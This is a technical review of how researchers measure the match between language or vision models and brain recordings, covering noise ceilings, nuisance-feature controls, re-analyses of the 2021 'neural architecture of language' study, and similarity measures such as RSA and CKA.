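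Leave-one-out prediction can in principle reach the true ceiling, because its regression can recombine the other people's voxels to match the target. But it needs a lot of data. In one of the recordings that Maier and colleagues analysed, 296 voxels from each of 15 other people would give 4,440 predictors for only 1,976 time points, so the regression also fits noise. This can push the estimate below even the leave-one-out correlation.

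These results hold only if the noise is independent between trials and any autocorrelation in it fades quickly. If trials share noise, such as a slow scanner drift, every estimator counts that noise as signal and overestimates the ceiling. Filtering out slow drifts largely solves this.

### Checking the estimators on simulations and recordings

Maier and colleagues tested their formulas on simulated recordings, where they knew the true ceiling. They placed 100 voxels on a grid and gave each underlying signal a location, so that nearby voxels followed it most strongly. To make the trials heterogeneous, they shifted these locations at random in each trial, by up to half the width of the grid in each direction.

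The simulations closely matched the formulas except when the signal was weak and there were few trials. In that case, the estimates from split-half reliability and across-trial variance were too high on average. Both methods can by chance produce a negative number under the square root, and researchers replace it with zero. Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues (2019), in *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses*, explain that this amounts to assuming no model could beat chance in that voxel. Errors in the other direction are not corrected, so the average rises.

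When trials were heterogeneous, the correlation between each trial and the mean across trials fell below the true ceiling once there were about eight trials or more, so it was no longer an upper bound. Leave-one-out prediction levelled off far below the true ceiling.

The researchers then applied the estimators to three sets of recordings. One person had seen 100 images 12 times each during fMRI, another had seen 200 images 80 times each during EEG, and 16 people had watched the same 48-minute television episode once during fMRI. As the number of trials grew, the estimates changed in much the same way as in the simulations. Split-half reliability and across-trial variance gave nearly the same values when one person saw the images repeatedly, and leave-one-out prediction gave higher values than leave-one-out correlation for the television episode.

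The results from real recordings are weaker evidence than the simulations, because nobody knows the true ceiling of a real recording. Maier and colleagues found that many combinations of settings reproduced the same curves with different true ceilings. For averaged trials, the true ceiling could be anywhere between the across-trial estimate and 1. None of the three data sets was a test of language on its own.

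### Stories that people hear only once

Repeating a story is harder than repeating an image because the listener already knows how the story ends. Kumar, Sumers and colleagues argue in *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* (2024) that a second hearing doesn't engage the same cognitive processes as the first. Antonello and colleagues' ten hearings of one story reduce the noise, but nine of them measure the response to a familiar story.

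Many language studies therefore use other people in place of repeated trials. Kumar and colleagues correlated each listener with the average of all listeners, including that listener. They expected the overlap to make the ceiling too high and their normalised scores too low. But one of their stories had 45 listeners, so each person's own noise contributed little to the average. Differences between people still lowered the estimate, so their ceiling may well have been too low.

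Leave-one-out prediction is the most common choice in language research. Maier and colleagues list ten studies that used it, all of them on language. Schrimpf and colleagues introduced it in 2021, in the study that reported a language model explaining 100% of the explainable variance in one data set. Researchers predict one participant from one other person, then from two, and so on, and fit a curve to the scores:

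v(x) = v₀ × (1 − exp(−x/τ))

Here x is the number of people, τ sets how quickly the curve levels off, and v₀, the estimated score with infinitely many people, is the ceiling. Maier and colleagues object that the curve levels off too soon and leaves out the regression's growing tendency to fit noise. Both problems make the ceiling too low, which may explain why models often score above it.

The extrapolation is especially uncertain with few participants. Kauf and colleagues based their ceiling of 0.32 on five people. *How does longer temporal context enhance multimodal narrative video processing* (2026) had four, which left at most three group sizes for fitting a curve with two unknowns. The highest correlation in any voxel was about 0.4, so even there the other viewers explained only about 16% of the variance. This hardly supports the researchers' conclusion that the data had little noise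 and varied little between people.

Some studies skip the extrapolation. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) predicted each participant from one other person, whose recording is just as noisy. Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, predicted each listener from the average of the others, which removes much of the noise and keeps the number of predictors small. Torrico Villanueva and colleagues trained a more elaborate model to predict each viewer from the other three. This model outperformed their film-based model across the brain, making it a more credible ceiling than the correlation between two viewings. The gap was largest in the dorsal attention network, which helps direct attention.

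A ceiling based on other people can still be useful for comparing brain areas. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) tested whether language models better predict areas that respond consistently to a concept, whether it appears in a sentence, a picture or a cloud of related words. Such areas might score higher only because their recordings are less noisy, so the researchers divided the scores by the ceiling. The correlation between consistency and model score was then 0.46 for sentences, 0.63 for word clouds and 0.02 for pictures. The researchers counted all three as support because all were positive, although 0.02 is almost no relationship.

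### Choosing an estimator and reporting the result

For averaged trials, Maier and colleagues recommend the across-trial variance method. It gives an unbiased estimate in the homogeneous regime if the recording is long enough, and a lower bound in the heterogeneous regime. The analyst first has to centre each trial on zero, then divide by n − 1 when calculating the variance between trials, because dividing by n makes the ceiling too high. Analysts who prefer split-half reliability should average over many random splits before taking the square root. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* takes the root for each split before averaging, which adds some bias.

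For single trials from one person under constant conditions, leave-one-out correlation gives a lower bound and trial-to-mean correlation gives an upper bound. The upper bound can fail if one trial is much less noisy than the rest. For trials from different people, Maier and colleagues advise against trial-to-mean correlation. They suggest calculating leave-one-out correlation and several versions of leave-one-out prediction, then using validation data to pick the highest for each voxel.

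When only a lower bound on the ceiling is available, they recommend reporting the normalised score as a range, from the raw score (correct if the ceiling is 1) to the raw score divided by the lower bound, capped at 1. A score of 0.3 with Kauf and colleagues' ceiling of 0.32 would then be reported as between 30% and 94% of the true ceiling. This is much less impressive than 94% alone, but it reflects how uncertain a ceiling estimated from five people is.

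Normalised scores can be misleading in voxels with very low ceilings. If the ceiling is 0.05 and a model scores 0.06 by chance, its normalised score is 120%. Antonello and colleagues found values above 100% in some voxels for this reason. A few such voxels can distort an average over the whole brain. Analysts can prevent this by leaving out voxels below a minimum ceiling, provided they set the minimum before seeing the model's scores.

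The ceiling also depends on what researchers count as signal. Maier and colleagues include everything reproducible in a person's response, even if it is unique to that person. To test whether a model captures what human brains have in common, researchers should count only the shared part, which gives a lower ceiling. The definition Maier and colleagues use also includes reproducible effects that don't come from neurons, so a model could get closer to the ceiling by predicting when a film makes viewers' hearts beat faster.

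## Ruling out simpler explanations of a good score

A language model can score close to the noise ceiling for uninteresting reasons. Its activations reflect the meaning of the text, but also how fast the speaker is talking, the position in the story and the most recent words. Researchers check for this by adding simple properties of the stimulus, known as nuisance features, to the regression and measuring how much the language model still contributes. They also run the same analysis on control models, such as a network with random weights, and compare the scores.

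### Splitting the explained variance

Variance partitioning takes three regressions: one using only the nuisance features, one using only the language model's activations, and one using both. Suppose their R² values on held-out data are 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12.

| Source of the explained variance | Calculation | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Only the language model | 0.12 − 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Only the nuisance features | 0.12 − 0.10 | 0.02 |
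| Either of them | 0.08 + 0.10 − 0.12 | 0.06 |

The language model explains 0.10 on its own. The nuisance features could have explained 0.06 of that, or 60%, and the model adds only 0.04. Hadidi and colleagues call this percentage Ω and calculate it for each participant:

Ω = [1 − (R²_both − R²_nuisance) / R²_model] × 100%

The calculation has to use R² because shares of variance can be added and subtracted, unlike correlations. If the predictions are well scaled, the three regressions in the example correlate with the recording at 0.28, 0.32 and 0.35. Doing the same subtraction with these correlations would put the shared part at about 80%.

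Overfitting can also distort the result. If the joint regression scored 0.09, below the language model's own score, the formula would give 90%. Hadidi and colleagues replace the joint score with the language model's own score whenever that is higher, which lowers the figure to 80%. They also use banded ridge to protect small groups of features such as word rate. Neither step helps when the language model explains almost none of the variance. If its R² is 0.002, an error of 0.001 in the joint score changes Ω by 50 percentage points.

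A high Ω doesn't prove that the brain responds to the nuisance features. In one of the data sets that Hadidi and colleagues used, people read sentences word by word, and the activity at many electrodes rose from the first word to the last. The researchers who recorded it attributed the rise to readers building up the meaning of the sentence. A word's position in the sentence predicts the same rise. Variance partitioning assigns the rise to both sets of features, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

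The language model's 0.04 may also be too high, because it can include the effect of a related feature missing from the regression, such as loudness.

### Which nuisance features to include

The right list depends on the recording, but most studies of speech need something like the following.

| Nuisance feature | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Word rate and phoneme rate | The response follows the pace of speech |
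| Loudness, sound spectrum and individual phonemes | The response follows the sound of the words |
| Silence, or whether a stimulus is present | The response only separates speech from rest |
| Position in the sentence, passage or story | The signal rises or falls steadily as the text goes on |
| Word frequency | Rare words produce larger responses |
| Static word embeddings | Single words matter, but their context doesn't |

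Static embeddings differ from other control variables because they represent the meanings of single words, which are part of what language researchers study. They belong in the regression as controls when the claim is about context.

Controls for pace and sound are common. Huth and colleagues used them in 2016, and Kumar, Sumers and colleagues later added an indicator for silence and gave the controls their own shared ridge penalty. Researchers have paid less attention to position. Hadidi and colleagues credit Antonello and colleagues with first pointing out the problem in story data. Antonello's group found a signal tied to position in the first 100 seconds of stories and dropped those seconds from the test set. A language model that encodes each token's position can predict such a signal, but GloVe can't, so the signal widens the gap between contextual and static embeddings for a reason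 unrelated to language.

### Control models

A good score can also come from the analysis or the network, rather than from any one property of the stimulus. Researchers test for this by replacing the language model's features with altered or artificial ones and repeating the regression.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Random features with the same number of columns | A large feature matrix can fit almost anything |
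| Random features that change as slowly as the real ones | Two slow signals correlate by chance |
| Real features shifted in time | Slow trends are enough, without matching moments |
| Untrained network | The tokeniser and architecture are enough, without learning |
| Words in shuffled order | The choice of words matters, but not their order |
| Shuffled blocks of a story | The general content matters, but not the exact sequence |
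| Context cut off at each sentence | Long context adds nothing |
| Context in reverse order | The direction of the context doesn't matter |
| Layers with swapped labels | The differences between layers are an artefact |

When a control scores as well as the language model, the conclusion depends on the control. If the control is a set of random features, the score is not evidence about language. If it is a language model with its context cut off at each sentence, the score may still be evidence about language, but it does not support a claim about long context.

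### A study of 43 models

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the largest comparisons of language models with brain recordings. They tested 43 models, from GloVe to GPT-2 XL, on three existing data sets, and used only recordings from brain areas that respond more to sentences than to strings of nonsense words.

| | Passages | Sentences | Stories |
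|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | fMRI | ECoG | fMRI |
| Participants | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Material | 168 short passages, read one sentence at a time | 52 eight-word sentences, read one word at a time | Eight stories of about five minutes, heard |
| Samples | 627 sentences | 416 words | 1,317 volumes |
| Signals to predict | 13,553 voxels | 97 electrodes | 60 regions |
| Noise ceiling | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
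| Normalised score of GPT-2 XL | Close to 100% | Close to 100% | 32% |

The passages come from two experiments, one with nine participants and the other with six, and some people took part in both.

GPT-2 XL had the best scores overall. Across models, the brain score correlated at 0.44 with how well a model predicted the next word, and it didn't correlate with performance on any other language task. Models that did well on one data set tended to do well on the others. Even untrained networks scored well above chance. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that "predictive processing fundamentally shapes the language comprehension mechanisms in the human brain", and that a network's architecture contributes a good deal to its match with the brain.

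On the sentences, a score of 100% of the noise ceiling corresponds to a correlation of 0.17, or about 3% of the variance in the recordings, which leaves little signal for ranking 43 models.

Hadidi and colleagues re-analysed the same recordings in 2026. Schrimpf and colleagues had used shuffled splits, ordinary least squares and the last token's vector. Hadidi and colleagues instead held out whole passages, sentences or stories, used ridge regression, and compared three ways of pooling tokens. They tested 36 of the original models and added newer ones, including four Llama models.

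### A baseline that encodes only closeness in time

To find out how much of the original result came from the splits, Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline with no linguistic content. Each sample in the data set starts with a 1 in its own column and a 0 in every other column. A filter then spreads these values across neighbouring samples in the same passage, sentence or story. For example, the second sentence of a four-sentence passage might get 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 and 0 in that passage's four columns, and 0 in the columns of every other passage.

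With shuffled splits, this baseline matched or beat GPT-2 XL on all three data sets. GPT-2 XL was never significantly better, whichever pooling method the researchers used and whether or not they penalised large weights. The baseline also accounted for over 80% of what GPT-2 XL explained on the passages, over 50% on the sentences and nearly 100% on the stories.

With contiguous splits, the baseline scores zero because the columns for a test passage contain only zeros in the training data. GPT-2 XL's scores also fell but stayed significantly above zero on all three data sets.

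Neighbouring sentences in a passage are about the same thing, so some of what the baseline predicts is probably a response to their content, and the result doesn't show that 80% of the original score on the passages was pure drift. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge this, but they object that nobody can separate drift from responses to content with shuffled splits, and that we can't learn anything about how people process language from a feature matrix with no words in it.

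### Layers, pooling and next-word prediction

Shuffled splits did not raise every score by the same amount, so they can distort comparisons between layers and models. On the passages, the early and late layers of GPT-2 XL scored highest with shuffled splits, while the middle layers scored highest with contiguous ones. Across the 48 layers, the correlation between the two sets of scores ranged from −0.60 to −0.86, depending on the pooling method. On the stories, the correlation was also negative with mean pooling (−0.65) and sum pooling (−0.44), but positive with the last token (0.46). On the sentences, the two kinds of split gave broadly similar patterns, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.61.

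Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) reported that middle layers did best. But the scores they released with their code show the opposite pattern for the passages, as Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) point out in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, an earlier version of the re-analysis. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues couldn't find out why.

The pooling method greatly affected the comparison between model types, even with contiguous splits. Schrimpf and colleagues had reported that one-directional (causal) transformers such as GPT-2 matched the brain better than bidirectional ones such as BERT. Hadidi and colleagues tested every one-directional transformer against every bidirectional one on the passages. When they used only the last token, 51.1% of these comparisons significantly favoured the one-directional model. With mean pooling, sum pooling or the best method for each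 model, fewer than 10% did.

The last token of each sentence was always a full stop. A one-directional model has processed the whole sentence only at that token, and it has to use the token's vector to predict what comes next. A bidirectional model can spread information about the sentence over all its tokens, so taking only the full stop's vector probably discards more of that information than it would for a one-directional model.

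The correlation between brain scores and next-word prediction also depended on the choice of models. With contiguous splits and the best pooling method for each model, it was significant on all three data sets if the comparison included static embeddings. Static embeddings predict the next word badly and score low on brain data, and two such points far from the rest can produce a correlation on their own. Among the 34 contextual models, the correlation was not significant on any data set. Agreement between data sets also depended on the static embeddings. Without them, models that did well on one data set also did well on another in only one of nine comparisons.

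Schrimpf and colleagues have responded to a smaller criticism, that they accidentally gave the models text from other passages as context. On their code page, *neural nlp*, they acknowledge the error but report that scores with and without it are very closely correlated. This correction doesn't address the splits.

### What position, word rate and static embeddings explain

Contiguous splits remove the leak but not the nuisance features, so Hadidi and colleagues built a second baseline from position and word rate. For the passages, the baseline used each sentence's position in its passage and its number of words. For the sentences, it used one feature that rose from the first word to the eighth and a set of features marking each position. For the stories, it used the number of words in each volume and signals that rose at the start of a story and then stayed level.

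This baseline matched static embeddings on the passages. It performed about as well as the contextual models on the sentences and better than them on the stories. Adding GloVe improved the baseline only on the passages, so the researchers left GloVe out for the sentences and stories. They then calculated how much of GPT-2 XL's explained variance the simple features could account for.

| | Passages | Sentences | Stories |
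|---|---|---|---|
| Simple features | Position, word rate and GloVe | Position and word rate | Position and word rate |
| Share of what trained GPT-2 XL explains | Over 85% | Over 80% | Nearly 100% |
| Signals that trained GPT-2 XL predicts significantly better | 3.4% of voxels | 4.7% of electrodes | None |
| Share of what untrained GPT-2 XL explains, from position and word rate alone | Over 98% | Over 98% | Over 98% |

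The results for trained GPT-2 XL held for three other language models, including one bidirectional transformer and one recurrent network.

On the passages, GPT-2 XL probably explains a small part of the brain recordings that the simple features don't. It scored significantly higher than those features with two of the three pooling methods. Feghhi and colleagues added features for the passages one group at a time, starting with sentence position and length, then static word vectors, then vectors for word sense and for sentence structure. The word-sense and sentence-structure vectors accounted for a little more of what GPT-2 XL explained.

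The same overlap makes these recordings a poor basis for deciding whether language models match the brain through word meanings or syntax. Kauf and colleagues had used the passages to argue that the match comes from word meanings and not from syntax. In the re-analysis, position and word rate accounted for about 55% of what GloVe explained and over 80% of what a set of syntactic features explained.

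### Why an untrained network scores above chance

The result for untrained networks had attracted a lot of interest because a network with random weights has learned nothing about language. If it still predicted brain activity, its architecture might process text in a brain-like way. Other researchers later designed a new architecture around that idea.

Feghhi and colleagues found a more mundane explanation, which is that adding up GPT-2's token vectors gives a measure of sentence length. GPT-2 passes numbers through a function that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and shrinks most negative ones towards zero, so the outputs have a positive average even if the inputs average zero. Every token's vector therefore contains a small positive component, and the sum of these components grows with the number of tokens. If the component is 0.1 per token, the sum is 1 for a ten-token sentence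 and 2 for a twenty-token sentence.

An untrained GPT-2 also encodes a sentence's position in the passage. GPT-2 adds a vector to each token according to its place in the text. Before training, these vectors are random, but they are the same for every text, so summing over a sentence's tokens gives similar results for the third sentences of two different passages.

On the passages, a regression on sentence length and position alone scored higher than any regression that included the untrained network. After correction for multiple tests, adding the network didn't significantly improve the prediction in any voxel. Hadidi and colleagues extended the result to the other two data sets.

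An untrained network is still a useful control, because it has the same tokeniser, number of columns and way of handling context as the trained network. If training doesn't raise the score, nothing the network learned helped to predict the brain recordings. But a trained network can score higher than the untrained one just because it has learned what individual words mean, so a comparison with static embeddings is still needed.

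### How far the re-analysis reaches

In June 2025, Samuel Nastase reviewed a draft of the re-analysis in *Open review of Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues*. He called the criticism of shuffled splits "unequivocally correct", but worried that readers would take it as a verdict on the whole field. He spot-checked papers from several research groups, which suggested to him that most published work had used contiguous splits or separate test stories. The published re-analysis supports him. Shuffled splits were concentrated in studies that reused the three data sets from 2021, and only one of 28 language studies on other data sets had used them. Hadidi and colleagues identified eight studies that used shuffled splits, only one of which clearly said so.

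Nastase also described the three data sets as "oddball". They have ten, five and five participants, and two consist of isolated sentences or short passages, which may give a contextual model little chance to outperform a static one. He pointed to larger studies that did find the link with next-word prediction, including one with fMRI from 100 people and MEG from 95.

Nastase also objected to the choice of voxels. The selection test finds regions that respond more strongly to any real sentence than to nonsense, but an encoding model needs activity that varies from one sentence to the next. Using regions with a uniformly strong response may therefore bias the comparison towards position and word rate and against a language model, and regions outside the selection might give a different result. Nastase didn't claim to know that this had happened, and Hadidi and colleagues list the issue among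 their limitations.

Small data sets also bias the result in the same direction. A GPT-2 XL layer has 1,600 columns, and the smaller passage experiment has 243 sentences. Ridge regression reduces overfitting but doesn't remove it, so overfitting to noise may have lowered the language model's accuracy more than that of a baseline with five columns. The figure for the stories is especially uncertain, because GPT-2 XL explained almost none of the variance there and Ω divides by that amount.

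The re-analysis is convincing for these recordings. It removes the 2021 study's main evidence that the brain is optimised for prediction, as well as its evidence for a brain-like model architecture. It does not show how much a language model would add to the same simple features with recordings from someone who had listened to hours of stories.

### Comparing every score with its strongest control

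Hadidi and colleagues tested explanations they had reason to suspect. A stricter approach is to run many controls and require the language model to beat the best of them. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) takes this approach with a test called L-PACT and applies it to three other data sets: Brain Treebank (recordings from electrodes inside the brains of patients watching films), the podcast ECoG recordings of Zada and colleagues, and MEG-MASC (MEG recordings of people listening to stories).

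L-PACT has four requirements:

1. The language model must predict held-out activity better than the nuisance features and better than the highest-scoring control.
2. Its pattern of relationships with the different recording sites must resemble the brain's own pattern more closely than any control's does.
3. Removing one property from its features, such as surprisal, must harm the prediction of matching responses more than the prediction of others.
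4. Its score must reach a set fraction of the noise ceiling.

A result has to meet all four requirements and hold across recordings. None of the 414 comparisons met the first requirement, and Jia classed all 146 combined results as explained by controls.

However, there were few good scores to explain. Of the 138 comparisons that used a correlation, only 35 had a positive score before any control was applied, whereas pure noise would make roughly half of them positive. When a language model's predictions are no better than chance, its failure to beat a control can't show that the control explains good predictions elsewhere.

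Jia checked whether the method can detect a real signal. An artificial signal planted in artificial data passed all four requirements, but the model predicted it with a score of 0.99, so this doesn't show that the method would find a weak signal. The response to sound is a more realistic check. The podcast's loudness predicted brain activity better than its controls did in six of eight usable recordings, but the median correlation was only 0.0065. Since the analysis barely detects the response to the sound of speech, it is unlikely to detect the effects of context.

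The third requirement matters because differences between scores can mislead when the scores themselves are near zero. In the MEG data, removing a property from the features lowered the average score by a seemingly large 0.10, from −0.0001. The predictions were already useless before the removal, so Jia rightly gave such drops no weight without a successful prediction first.

Comparing one score with the best of many controls also puts the language model at a disadvantage. Suppose the model and eight controls all have a true score of zero, and chance moves each measured score by about 0.05. The highest of the eight control scores will be 0.07 on average, so the model will appear to lose by that much. When Jia compared the language models with the average of the three best controls instead, 25 of the 414 comparisons passed the first requirement. Some of the controls are also language models,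 with their context cut off or reversed, so losing to one of them doesn't make a score spurious.

Six weeks later, Jia published *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*, which tested eight language models of up to 1.7 billion parameters on the same three data sets. It treated prediction as a finding in its own right, separate from claims about shared organisation or shared computations. This time 67 of 432 results, or about 16%, beat the nuisance features and the strongest control: 38 of 144 from Brain Treebank, 29 of 144 from the podcast and none of 144 from MEG.

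The increase from zero to 67 passing comparisons is partly due to the recording methods used. In the first study, 378 of the 414 comparisons used MEG, which produced no passes in either study, and only 36 used electrodes in or on the brain. At the second study's success rate, about eight of those 36 would have passed, so the rest of the difference probably comes from the models and the rules for combining results.

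The 67 successes are weaker than they look, because each is an average for one combination of language model, layer and linguistic property, and a few recordings can make that average positive. The median share of participants with a positive average was 12.5% among the successful podcast results and 5% among those for Brain Treebank. Raw correlations, averaged over participants, were 0.006 for Brain Treebank, 0.003 for the podcast and −0.0001 for MEG, and none differed reliably from zero. Of the 11,232 scores, 5,541 (49%) were positive, which is again what noise would produce, although Jia describes positive scores as widespread.

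Averaging over all eligible electrodes probably contributed to these low scores. Many of the electrodes lie in tissue that doesn't respond to language, so a strong match at a few sites can disappear in the average. Hadidi and colleagues avoided this by using only the 97 electrodes that responded to sentences. Selecting electrodes similarly, with a separate task or with training data, would produce a clearer score to test with Jia's controls.

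## Similarity matrices and other measures besides one-way regression

A regression from model to brain can score well even if most of the model's activations have nothing to do with the brain, because it can give those activations weights near zero. It also needs enough data to estimate thousands of weights. So researchers also use other measures. Some test whether stimuli that produce similar activations in the model also produce similar responses in a brain region, which doesn't require fitting any weights. Others use regression to predict the model's activations from the brain recordings, or compare a model's scores across many brain regions.

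### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares distances between stimuli. Suppose a person and a vision model both see pictures of a dog, a cat, a car and a bus.

1. For each picture, list the model's activations in one layer.
2. Compute the distance between the lists for every pair of pictures, usually as 1 minus their correlation. Four pictures give six pairs.
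3. Do the same with the voxel responses in one brain region.
4. Rank the six distances within each system and correlate the two sets of ranks.

| Pair | Model distance | Brain distance | Model rank | Brain rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and cat | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog and car | 0.9 | 0.8 | 6 | 5 |
| Dog and bus | 0.8 | 0.9 | 5 | 6 |
| Cat and car | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3 | 3 |
| Cat and bus | 0.7 | 0.7 | 4 | 4 |
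| Car and bus | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

With m pairs, no ties and a difference d between the two ranks of each pair, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (m(m² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2) / (6 × 35) = 0.94

Researchers usually arrange the distances in a representational dissimilarity matrix, a square table with one row and one column per stimulus. Both matrices here are four by four, regardless of how many activations the layer has or how many voxels the region has, so RSA needs no regression to link activations to voxels.

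Four pictures are far too few for a real study. The six distances aren't independent, since each picture contributes to three of them, so researchers test significance by shuffling the pictures' labels rather than the distances. Of the 24 ways to label four pictures, two give a correlation of 0.94: the original labeling and the one that swaps "car" and "bus" in the brain data. The p-value is therefore 2/24, or 0.08. The number of distances grows quickly with the number of pictures. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues used 62 images of objects in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, which give 1,891 distances.

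### Centred kernel alignment and nearest neighbours

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses similarities instead of distances. Let X be the model's feature matrix and Y the matrix of brain responses, each with one row per stimulus and with every column centred on zero. The matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ then contain the dot product of every pair of rows, which is large when two stimuli produce strong and similar patterns. CKA is

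CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(ΣKᵢⱼ² × ΣLᵢⱼ²)

where the sums run over all pairs i and j, including each stimulus with itself. The result lies between 0 and 1.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap compares only the closest neighbours of each stimulus. For every stimulus, the researcher finds the k nearest others in the model and the k nearest in the brain, and calculates the fraction that appear in both sets. The score is the average of these fractions. In the example, the overlap is 1 for k = 1, because dog and cat are each other's nearest neighbours in both systems, and so are car and bus. For k = 2 it falls to 0.875, because the dog's second neighbour is the bus in the model but the car in the brain.

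Each measure is blind to some differences between model and brain.

| Measure | What it compares | Changes that don't affect the score |
|---|---|---|
| RSA with ranks | The order of the distances | Stretching the distances without changing their order |
| Linear CKA | The sizes of the similarities | Rotating the activations, or multiplying them all by one number |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Which stimuli are closest | Rearranging distant stimuli without bringing them closer |
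| Regression from model to brain | Each voxel's response | Adding activations unrelated to the brain, if there is enough data |

### Doing without a fitted map

RSA, CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap have no weights to estimate, so they can't overfit and don't need separate training data. This is a major advantage when a study has a few dozen stimuli and a layer has thousands of activations.

A fitted map can also hide differences between models. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) describes the mapping step as a major reason it is unclear why very different networks predict brain responses equally well. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) tested how well various measures distinguish families of models, and found that stricter measures and those that involve no fitting did better. The test assumes that models from the same family are more alike than models from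 different families, which is reasonable but not always true.

The disadvantage of RSA is that every model activation counts towards the score, even if the brain region has nothing like it. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) gives another argument for fitted maps, which is that a good mechanistic model of the brain should predict the activity of its neurons, and RSA compares only summaries of that activity.

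Some researchers combine similarity comparisons with regression. Storrs and colleagues compared nine networks with human IT (inferior temporal cortex), both directly and after fitting weights on the networks' principal components to the brain data. Once trained and fitted, all nine networks predicted the distances between the region's response patterns well. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) reports plain RSA and CKA alongside versions that first use regression to predict the brain responses and then compare the predictions with the recordings.

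Measures that involve no fitting still need controls for simple properties of the stimulus. If long sentences produce similar activations in a model and similar responses in a brain region, RSA will show a match that is due only to length.

### Why measures rank models differently

Suppose a brain region carries a single signal. Model A contains exactly that signal, plus an unrelated one with nine times its variance. Model B contains only one signal, which correlates with the region's at 0.7.

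| | Correlation after regression | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Model B | 0.70 | 0.49 |

A scores higher with regression because regression can discard the unrelated signal, but B scores higher with CKA because that signal dominates the distances between stimuli in A. Each ranking reflects a real difference, since A contains more information about the region's response and B's overall organisation is closer to the region's.

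Similar reversals occur in real scores. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, compared 47 vision models with fMRI from ten people who watched three-second video clips. One model had learned to remove noise from images and another to label the objects in them. In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, the noise-removing model scored higher with RSA (0.09 against 0.07), but the labelling model scored higher with regression (an R² of 0.08 against 0.02). All four scores are low, and the small RSA difference may be due to chance.

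*Contravariance Theory* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect RSA and CKA to disagree at low scores. Once differences in scale and duplicated features are removed, both measures must approach 1 as two systems approach a perfect match. They needn't agree when the match is poor, and in most comparisons with brain recordings the match is far from perfect.

The choice of measure has mattered less in some language studies. Fodor reanalyzed six fMRI data sets, with 74 participants in total, using both regression and RSA. The two methods generally ranked the models similarly, and large language models beat static embeddings only modestly and not on every data set. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2026) also found that earlier correlations between language models and fMRI held up with new similarity measures.

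The choice of stimuli can matter more than the choice of measure. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) studied speech models rather than brains so they could check each model against a known answer. Two resonant frequencies of the vocal tract largely determine how similar vowels sound, so Khaous and Wisniewski could measure the distances between vowels directly from the audio. They used RSA to test how well 27 representations of speech reproduced those distances in 15 languages.

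Trained speech models beat simple sound features by about 0.05. But using a different set of the same number of vowels changed the gap between two representations by 0.15 on average, while changing the number of vowels had almost no effect. A ranking based on one set of pictures or sentences could therefore change with another set, even if both sets are large.

### The Platonic Brain

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent the world more similarly as they become larger and more capable. If this is because they are all recovering the same structure in the world, their representations might also become more similar to the brain's.

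Testing the idea is difficult because making a network wider or deeper can inflate its similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what it represents. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. When they corrected for it by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data, most of the apparent convergence in global measures such as CKA disappeared, but agreement about nearest neighbours remained.

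In *The Platonic Brain*, Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis with EEG and fMRI recordings from six people who watched three hours of the television series *The Big Bang Theory*. The researchers ran the EEG through 14 "foundation models" (networks trained on large collections of EEG) from five families. They ran the video through vision models and written descriptions of the scenes through language models. They divided the recordings into 5- to 10-second windows and compared the models' activations using CKA and the overlap of each window's five nearest neighbours.

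Because neighbouring windows resemble each other, the researchers used circular shifts instead of simple shuffling to get their baseline. With 1,080 windows, they computed the score at all 1,079 possible shifts. Each real score was the best over all pairs of layers, so they also took the best pair at every shift. They then subtracted the average shifted score from the real one to find how much of the match depended on the windows being correctly aligned in time.

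Two models' activations can match only because both change slowly, and shifting one sequence in time reveals this. The problem is particularly clear with nearest neighbours. Suppose both models' activations change so slowly that the nearest neighbours of each window are always the windows just before and after it. The models then agree perfectly about neighbours, even if one sequence is shifted by an hour, because each window's nearest neighbours are still the windows next to it.

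When EEG models from different families were compared, all 78 comparisons scored above the baseline with nearest neighbours, and 75 of 78 did with CKA. This isn't very surprising, since the models had all processed the same recordings, including the same noise. The nearest-neighbour scores were also low, averaging between 0.04 and 0.08 for each model on a scale from 0 to 1.

Comparisons with vision models show why claims about model size need a baseline. The raw overlap between FEMBA, a family of EEG models, and DINOv2, a family of vision models, rose as FEMBA grew from 8 million to 78 million parameters, but the shifted baseline rose about as fast. All but one of the matches exceeded the baseline, which indicates some real correspondence, but the margin did not consistently increase with size. The raw overlap may have risen simply because the larger models produced smoother activations.

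Waehner and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared vision and language models directly with fMRI. The matches exceeded the baseline by much more than with EEG, but within each model family, the baseline rose almost exactly in step with the raw score. A graph of raw scores against model size would therefore have appeared to show models converging with the brain.

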